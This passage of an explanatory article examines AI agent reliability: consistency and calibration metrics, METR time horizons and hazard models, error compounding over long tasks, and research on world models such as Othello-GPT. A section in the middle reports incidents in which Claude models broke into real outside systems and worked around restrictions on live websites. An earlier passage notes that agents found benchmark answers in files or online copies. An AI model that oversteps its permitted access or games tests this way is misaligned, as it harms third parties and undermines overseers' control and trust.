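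The overall trend hides large differences between the metrics. Calibration improved noticeably, and newer models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents also handled faulty tools well, but some had more trouble with reworded instructions than with real technical failures, the reverse of what one would expect from ordinary software. Outcome consistency stayed low, and on GAIA some of the newest models had become worse at telling their successes from their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always pick the same one.

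Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes current scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. In late November 2026, the most reliable agent scored 0.87 for reliability and 74.6% for accuracy, while the most accurate agent scored 0.85 and 80.0%. At the bottom, an agent scored 0.69 and 16.7%. The newest models in the table are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from spring 2026. According to Princeton, the finding still holds for them. All three are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA.

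The same general trend also held after the team fixed two problems and added the new models. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded half the time. Agents could also sometimes find GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

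Calling the reliability gain "small" can be misleading, though, because an agent that fails five tasks out of six still scores 0.69 on reliability, so other agents can beat it by at most 0.31. The most reliable agent closes 58% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, and about 70% of the gap between 16.7% and 100% accuracy. Accuracy has still improved more than reliability by this measure, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

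### Models released since the spring

The tracker doesn't yet include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, so it can't show whether the finding applies to the strongest models. The best evidence on their consistency is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants, such as the same puzzle with different names or colors. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

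The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen right answers.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
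| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra closely matches the steady agent. It gets about 2% of the questions wrong every time and nearly all the others right every time, so retrying hardly changes its results. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, solves as many questions at least once but is more erratic. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, is more erratic still. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from questions a model always gets wrong and half from questions it gets right only some of the time.

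These figures understate how well the models usually do on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test. The differences between models are still informative. Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September 2026, and by November its successor had raised the score for whole families from 49.7% to 73.7%. Consistency on short questions can therefore improve quickly, and the slow progress up to spring 2026 is a poor guide to what has happened since.

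Models are less consistent when they work as agents on longer tasks, partly because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. GPT-6 Astra answers 94.9% of the easy questions correctly four times out of four, but it completes fewer than half of the tasks on ShellBench three times out of three. Koc and colleagues didn't test the models of 2024 and 2025, so their results can't show how fast agents are becoming more consistent.

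### Whether the metrics are independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of raw accuracy. On the tracker, however, the two are closely linked. Across its 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. (This and the following correlations are calculated from the published scores.)

Most of that link comes from predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The Brier score makes some correlation between predictability and accuracy inevitable. An agent that always reported its average accuracy as its confidence would score 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even though it would be no better at identifying its own failures.

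An agent can score well on outcome consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, mostly for this reason, though few customers would call it reliable. An agent that completes 66.5% of its tasks scores only 0.69.

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews of scientific papers, argued that if several of the metrics rise and fall together, averaging them counts the same property more than once. The reviewer also objected to the equal weights, since a bank cares far more about harmful errors than about varying costs. Both criticisms seem partly right, but they apply mainly to the overall score. The separate metrics remain useful because two agents with equal accuracy can still differ on each of them.

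Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. This is their answer to a more basic objection, that reliability will come on its own as models improve. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its remaining failures stopped mattering. They don't expect systems based on language models to reach that level on the current path.

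The same post also calculates, more optimistically, that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. Rabanser and colleagues reject this forecast because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess and matches experience in other kinds of engineering, but nobody has yet tracked AI agents through enough of these steps to confirm it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on easy but deliberately awkward questions, which is still below 99%.

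### Two benchmarks and a missing human baseline

Two benchmarks can show that accuracy and reliability can differ, but not how reliable a model is in general. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. The τ-bench set has only 26 tasks, so each makes up nearly 4% of the accuracy score. The PREreview reviewer noted that neither benchmark covers medicine, law or financial analysis, where failures have worse consequences.

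The results also depend on the harness, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, while Koc and colleagues ran nearly all of their models in five. Among the five best models, a model's pass rates in its best and worst harnesses differed by a median of 9.6 percentage points. Within a single harness, the pass rates of the best and worst of those models differed by a median of 7.9 points. Some of a model's apparent unreliability may therefore come from its harness, which is easier to replace than the model.

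The biggest gap is that hardly anyone has measured people in the same way. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, but Rabanser and colleagues report no human scores for consistency, robustness or predictability. A clerk who handles the same refund request five times over several weeks may well decide it differently on different occasions. Without human scores, a consistency score of 0.7 can't show whether an agent is less consistent than the person it might replace.

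Kelly and colleagues come closest to providing a human baseline. Four people answered the original question in each family, without calculators or other aids, and averaged 90.8% correct. Twelve of the 18 models did better on a single try. The human score is inflated because the final test includes only questions that at least three of the four people had solved. Before that filter, people got 80.3% right.

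No person in the study answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the last column of the table. If people's mistakes were random and independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 21% of the time, far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. Real people probably do better than that, because some of their mistakes have lasting causes, so they would miss the same questions each time and get the others right. Still, it would be rash to assume that they are more consistent than the best models on questions like these.

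Other people can guess where a person will make mistakes, which is an advantage over models that these scores don't measure. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. The models did worst on tasks such as counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest for people. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across question categories. A manager who judges difficulty by their own experience will therefore tend to check a model's work in the wrong places.

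### How bad the failures are

A pass rate counts all failures equally, even though many are trivial. In ShellBench's restaurant task, the agent chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Most of the others failed only because the task also required the agent to name every file that supported its choice, and it left some out. A person who just wanted somewhere to eat would have been happy with nearly all of these answers.

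Conversely, an agent sometimes does what its user asked but breaks an important rule in the process. Of the ShellBench attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 11.2% failed at least one safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email. Koc and colleagues didn't measure how much harm these failures would do in practice. Their count may be too high, because an AI model did the grading, and people who reviewed 17 of the safety failures it recorded agreed with only 10.

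Severe failures have occurred outside simulations. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. An accuracy score counts such a run as a success if the model completes its task.

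A month later Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

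## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that works on its own for hours takes hundreds of actions, and any of them can go wrong. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing an n-step task is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. By this reasoning, a model can do very well on short questions and still fail most long tasks.

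The same formula also gives grounds for optimism, because small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish. At 99% per step, an agent can take 69 steps before its chance of success falls to about half, while at 99.9% it can take 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the agent could finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues made this point in 2025 in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

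Both arguments rest on strong assumptions. An agent with 99% accuracy per step might instead misunderstand one task in a hundred from the start, get every step of it wrong, and do the other ninety-nine perfectly. It would then finish 99% of its 100-step tasks. Agents can also notice and fix mistakes, and some mistakes don't matter. So pⁿ is only a first guess to compare with how often agents actually finish long tasks.

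### Time horizons and half-lives

Most of the data on how errors add up over long tasks come from METR, which introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each agent then tries the same tasks, normally six times each, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at every task length. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which its chance of success is 50% and 80%.

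A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University showed that a simple model fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve. The model gives each agent a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that has made no fatal error so far has the same chance of making one in the next stretch of the task, however far it has got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls the 50% horizon the agent's half-life.

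Ord uses the model to explain why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T₅₀. Setting this equal to a success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

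T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

For an 80% success rate, the ratio of logarithms is 0.32. METR measured time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considers that close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the data are.

The table applies the formula to an illustrative agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. The last column converts each gap into time by assuming that horizons double every 3.6 months, the current pace according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

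| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours | none |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3½ minutes | 34 months |

Reaching 99% reliability means closing a 69-fold gap, which takes about 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If an agent finishes 40-hour tasks half the time today, its successor in about two years would finish them 99% of the time. Each further nine of reliability would take another year. Ord did the same calculation with the 2025 doubling time of seven months and found that each further nine would take two years.

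These delays depend on the hazard being constant, the doubling continuing at its present pace, and the horizons at every success rate growing equally fast. METR's original data support the last condition for the two rates it measured, with doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, but they don't extend to 99%.

### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

Many jobs need much better than 80% reliability, so a measured 99% horizon would be more useful than a calculated one. METR gives several reasons for not publishing a measured figure. Accurate measurement would take many more tasks than it has, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails only once in a hundred attempts. The tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people reliably. The results would also depend heavily on the statistical method and on any broken tasks in the set.

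If 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible because of a mistake in their instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent scores 98% and appears to have no 99% horizon. Broken tasks are common enough for this to matter. For example, half of τ-bench's airline tasks were discarded because of such problems. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which is plausible but unmeasured.

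Calculating the 99% horizon is risky too, because the answer depends on the shape of the curve, and Ord has since changed his mind about that shape. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his 2026 conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard rates decline as a task goes on. Other researchers had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail. In this curve, the chance of finishing is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T₅₀)^κ, where κ is 1 for a constant hazard and less than 1 for a declining one. The researchers estimated that κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

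An agent with a declining hazard has more of its failures early than a constant-hazard agent with the same 50% horizon. It is therefore less reliable on tasks shorter than the horizon and more reliable on longer ones. The table shows the difference for a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Hazard | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (κ = 1) | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 25% |
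| Declining slowly (κ = 0.9) | 11 hours | 22 minutes | 27% |
| Declining fast (κ = 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 35% |

With the fastest decline, the 99% horizon is 2 minutes instead of 35, and the wait for 99% reliability grows from 22 months to about three years.

Figures from spring 2026 also suggest a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than the half-life model predicts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, no model had an 80% horizon above 1.5 hours on April 20. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was therefore at most about an eighth of its 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard implies about a third. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even at 5.3 hours the ratio would be at most 0.28.

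The 35 minutes in the first table is therefore probably too high. A current agent with a one-week horizon might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

### Hard tasks and late failures

Zhao shows that a declining hazard doesn't reveal what happens during a task, because METR compares different tasks of different lengths and never observes one task at two lengths. The curve therefore doesn't support the claim, for instance, that an agent is safe once it has understood the problem.

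In a hypothetical set of tasks, half are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its half-life is 100 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones, and both hazards are constant. In the first hour, the agent fails on about 25% of the tasks. By the end of the eighth hour, it has failed on nearly all the hard tasks, so in the ninth it fails on only about 1% of those that remain. The hazard for the whole set therefore falls steeply, even though the hazard on each task stays constant.

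Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves a stronger version: the right mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce any declining curve of the kinds researchers have fitted, even if the hazard *rises* during each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether this is happening.

There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR tested a GPT-5 agent, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs in METR's data for 26 models. All of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60%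 expected if only the task's length and luck mattered.

So a "50% chance" on a two-hour task depends partly on which two-hour task it is. This makes real agents look less like one that might slip at any minute and more like the steady agent in the pass^k comparison. One reanalysis that Zhao cites measured how much the horizon shrinks if the agent has to succeed four times out of four. With a constant hazard and equally difficult tasks, it would shrink by a factor of four, but in METR's data it shrank by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4.

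An anonymous paper, also cited by Zhao, used repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty and concluded that hazards rise during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But the correction assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which METR's data can't confirm.

Zhao tested the assumption with an arithmetic exercise. The model starts with a one-digit number, multiplies it by the first number in one list, adds the first number in another, and repeats this with each following pair. A program can check every step. Zhao made 100 such problems and gave each to Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions.

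The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. Three further experiments also found a drop, including one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b. With that model, the share of runs with the first 48 steps right fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 steps.

The model performed much worse in the second half of the long task than in the first. In the first experiment, its success rate over all 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the model had been as reliable in the second half as in the first. Multiplying the success rates of short pieces would have given a forecast that was much too high.

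Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. In one experiment, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only 24 steps, and found that the lists explained more of the drop than the request for extra steps did. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half. An agent's software might avoid some of these errors by showing the model only the part of the input it needs. The exercise is artificial, both models are small, and neither could use a calculator or go back and test its answer. The experiments show that steps can get harder inside a longer task, but they don't measure how much harder they get for the best agents of late 2026.

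### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula pⁿ counts every mistake as fatal, but a programmer who mistypes a variable name sees an error message and corrects it. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors before they do harm, its chance of finishing is

(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them finishes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At the same error rate, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors finishes 37% of the time, and one that repairs 99% finishes 90% of the time. Over long tasks, improving an agent's ability to catch errors can therefore help as much as lowering its error rate.

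Software work suits this kind of recovery. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent may write faulty code dozens of times during such a task and still succeed, because it can use the failing tests to locate the errors. Counting its wrong steps would therefore be of little help in predicting whether it will finish.

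An agent can't repair every error. It can rewrite a bad function, but it can't recall an email or recover a file it deleted without a backup. It also has to notice the error, and a model that misread the instructions at the start will probably misread them again when it checks its work. Ord took the good fit of his constant-hazard model as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This evidence is weaker now that he has given up the constant-hazard assumption and Zhao has shown how little can be inferred about single tasks from the curve.

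Early mistakes can make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long, simple task, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models became more likely to err when their own earlier errors were in their input. Using larger models didn't fix this. Reasoning models, however, didn't show the effect and could carry out much longer tasks, which is a reason not to apply the older results to current agents.

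People may recover from mistakes better than agents do. Ord points out that METR's human contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people catch and repair their mistakes. It may also be because the group mixed strong and weak contractors, in which case the strong ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks, as the easy tasks do in the example above.

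The same figures show that people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents' success rate with the human rate at each task length, instead of with a fixed rate such as 80%. This would make agents look better on the longest tasks, where the human success rate is low. It seems a fairer test of whether an agent could replace METR's contractors, but they were new to each task and were told to work as fast as possible. An employer would want to compare the agent with someone who knows the job.

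### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026, the best models were nearly too capable for METR's tasks to measure. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The data on human completion times were also weakest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the other 26. Small decisions about the analysis then began to affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

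On November 20, METR published the assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It covers public models and the abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set of tasks includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

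The exponential trend has continued. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If "finish" means succeeding 50% of the time, METR's usual headline rate, the agent in the tables above is close to a real one. In January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

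The pace of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its average times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

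It is also unclear whether equal multiples mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set was for AI and compared this with how long the task took people. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This matters more for the history of the trend than for current models, which passed that range long ago. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to rule out a similar flat or steep stretch among the longer tasks that METR is now adding.

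METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with full instructions, clear criteria for success and no need to negotiate with colleagues. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

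Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use in their own research. He compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with estimates for the same models, made by extending METR's trend using other benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight because Naam compared extrapolations with company data on different work. But statistical details alone can't easily explain a gap that large, and it fits METR's own warnings about messy work.

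How hard it is to do work reliably depends on whether its steps rely on each other, as well as on its length. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share them out. An agent that gets 90% of such problems right produces 900 good answers, even though its chance of getting all of them right, pⁿ, is practically zero. Success rates need to be multiplied only where later steps depend on earlier ones, so an office that can divide its work into short pieces and check each one needs much less from an agent than the total hours suggest.

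The November update also tested models on work that calls for judgment, which is the hardest kind to check. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who developed the reliability metrics, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

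*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness when it asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The test used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. Another human researcher would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Because the human figure is also well below 100%, some of the model's "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

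These tests matter for long tasks because an agent has to notice an error before it can fix it. When code fails a test, the agent gets a clear signal within seconds. But if it chooses a poor research question in the first hour, the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody reads the finished paper, which can still be poor even if every later step was correct.

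## What counts as understanding the world

An agent can notice a mistake that no test reveals only if it had expected a different result. Such expectations come from a world model, an internal representation of a situation's state and rules that lets a system predict the effects of a change. Sceptics who say that generative models don't understand cause and effect usually mean that these systems have poor world models or none.

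People use the term in several ways. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, complained that it "is quickly becoming a buzzword", as Fortune (2026) reported. He uses it for something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, turn this idea into a formula, which in simplified form is

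p(next state | current state, action)

A world model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and what the agent does. A system that can't see everything, such as a robot in front of a closed cupboard, also has to infer the present state from what it has observed so far. Some researchers also want a world model to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

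### Prediction, intervention and counterfactuals

"Understanding" can refer to at least four abilities: predicting what usually comes next, representing the present state, knowing what an intervention would change, and working out what would have happened otherwise. A system can have one without the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Predicting what usually comes next is association. Representing the present state helps with questions at all three levels, though it isn't one of them.

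Suppose a caretaker looks after 100 office plants, half in dry soil and half in moist soil. The plants in moist soil stay upright whether or not anyone waters them. Those in dry soil droop by the next day 30% of the time with water and 80% of the time without it. The caretaker mostly waters the plants that need it, watering 40 in dry soil and 10 in moist soil.

| | Plants that droop |
|---|---|
| Among the 50 the caretaker watered | 24% |
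| Among the 50 the caretaker didn't water | 16% |
| If the caretaker watered all 100 | 15% |
| If the caretaker watered none | 40% |

The first two rows show associations. A visitor who sees the caretaker water a plant should think it more likely to droop than its neighbors, but would be wrong to conclude that water makes plants droop, as the last two rows show. Those rows are about interventions. Pearl writes the probability that a plant droops after an intervention as P(droop | do(water)), instead of P(droop | water). The two probabilities differ because dry soil leads to both watering and drooping. A visitor could find the effect of watering by comparing only plants in equally dry soil.

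A counterfactual question is about how a particular past event would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if a plant in dry soil went without water and drooped, would it have stayed upright if the caretaker had watered it? Of 100 such plants, 80 would droop without water and 30 would droop with it. If water never harms a dry plant, it would rescue 50 of the 80, so the chance is 62.5%. But if the 20 plants that stay upright without water would droop when watered, water would rescue 70 of the 80, and the chance is 87.5%. Someone could know how often plants in the whole group droop under every intervention and still be unable to tell which answer is right.

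A language model learns associations between words, but those words include reports of experiments, gardening advice and arguments about who was to blame for a plant's death. The model can therefore answer many questions at all three levels by repeating what people have already worked out. To test whether it can work out such answers itself, researchers need questions that it can't answer by repetition.

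### Tests of behavior and tests of internals

One way to test understanding is to change a case slightly and check whether the answer changes as it should. Advice about watering a plant should change if the soil goes from dry to soaked, but not if the caretaker's name changes. Two nearly identical cases with different correct answers are called a minimal pair. Researchers have built such pairs for physical events, and false-belief tests apply the same idea to what people think. A system has shallow understanding if it succeeds on familiar cases but fails when surface features no longer match the underlying causes.

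The other approach is to look inside the model. As a neural network processes its input, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact about the situation from these activations, such as whether the soil is dry. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats a matching change in the output as strong evidence that the model uses the information.

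### Othello-GPT

The classic result about a model's internals comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, without giving it the board or the rules.

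"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had merely memorized "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of the game. Probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. Editing the activations to match a slightly different board shifted the network's predictions towards the moves that were legal on that board. The network had learned to keep track of the board and was using this information to predict moves.

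Later work mostly strengthened this result. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, so it was somewhat unclear whether the network or the probe was working out the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a simple linear probe was enough if it labeled discs as "mine" and "yours" for the player to move, instead of black and white. They could also steer the network's predictions by adding a list of numbers to its activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout.

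*MetaOthello* (2026) trained individual networks on multiple games with different rules. Using a probe fitted to ordinary Othello to change a network's representation of the board in a variant worked about as well as using one fitted to the variant. The network apparently reused much of the same representation for both games.

Othello is a small game with complete and fixed rules. A network that tracks its 64 squares shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a representation of the underlying state, but it doesn't show that a chatbot tracks the people and objects in a story equally well.

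### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Nearly all of Othello-GPT's moves are legal, but legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show why with a version of Connect Four that has seven very tall columns. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

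Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should find the continuations that are legal in one but not the other.

They applied these tests to networks that gave directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes between places where real taxi rides began and ended. A second learned from the shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third learned from random walks through the streets. The three networks gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

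But the first network passed the same-position test only 10% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues rebuilt the street map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions at the random-walk network's error rate. The map rebuilt from those directions was much closer to the real one.

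They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid when each turn had a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of being replaced at random.

| Training data | Same-position test | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
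| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first network is a good example of shallow understanding. Its directions were nearly perfect until something unusual happened, and then they often failed, probably because efficient routes never show a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

The third network complicates the sceptics' argument. Its map was also incoherent, and it failed the same-position test half the time, but it handled detours almost perfectly. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a system fragile, and more varied training data can remove most of the fragility without fixing the map. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on artificial games handled forced moves well but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

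### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

They trained a network with 109 million adjustable settings on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions. On new systems it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then gave it a small amount of further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

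m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that had worked out Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn this.

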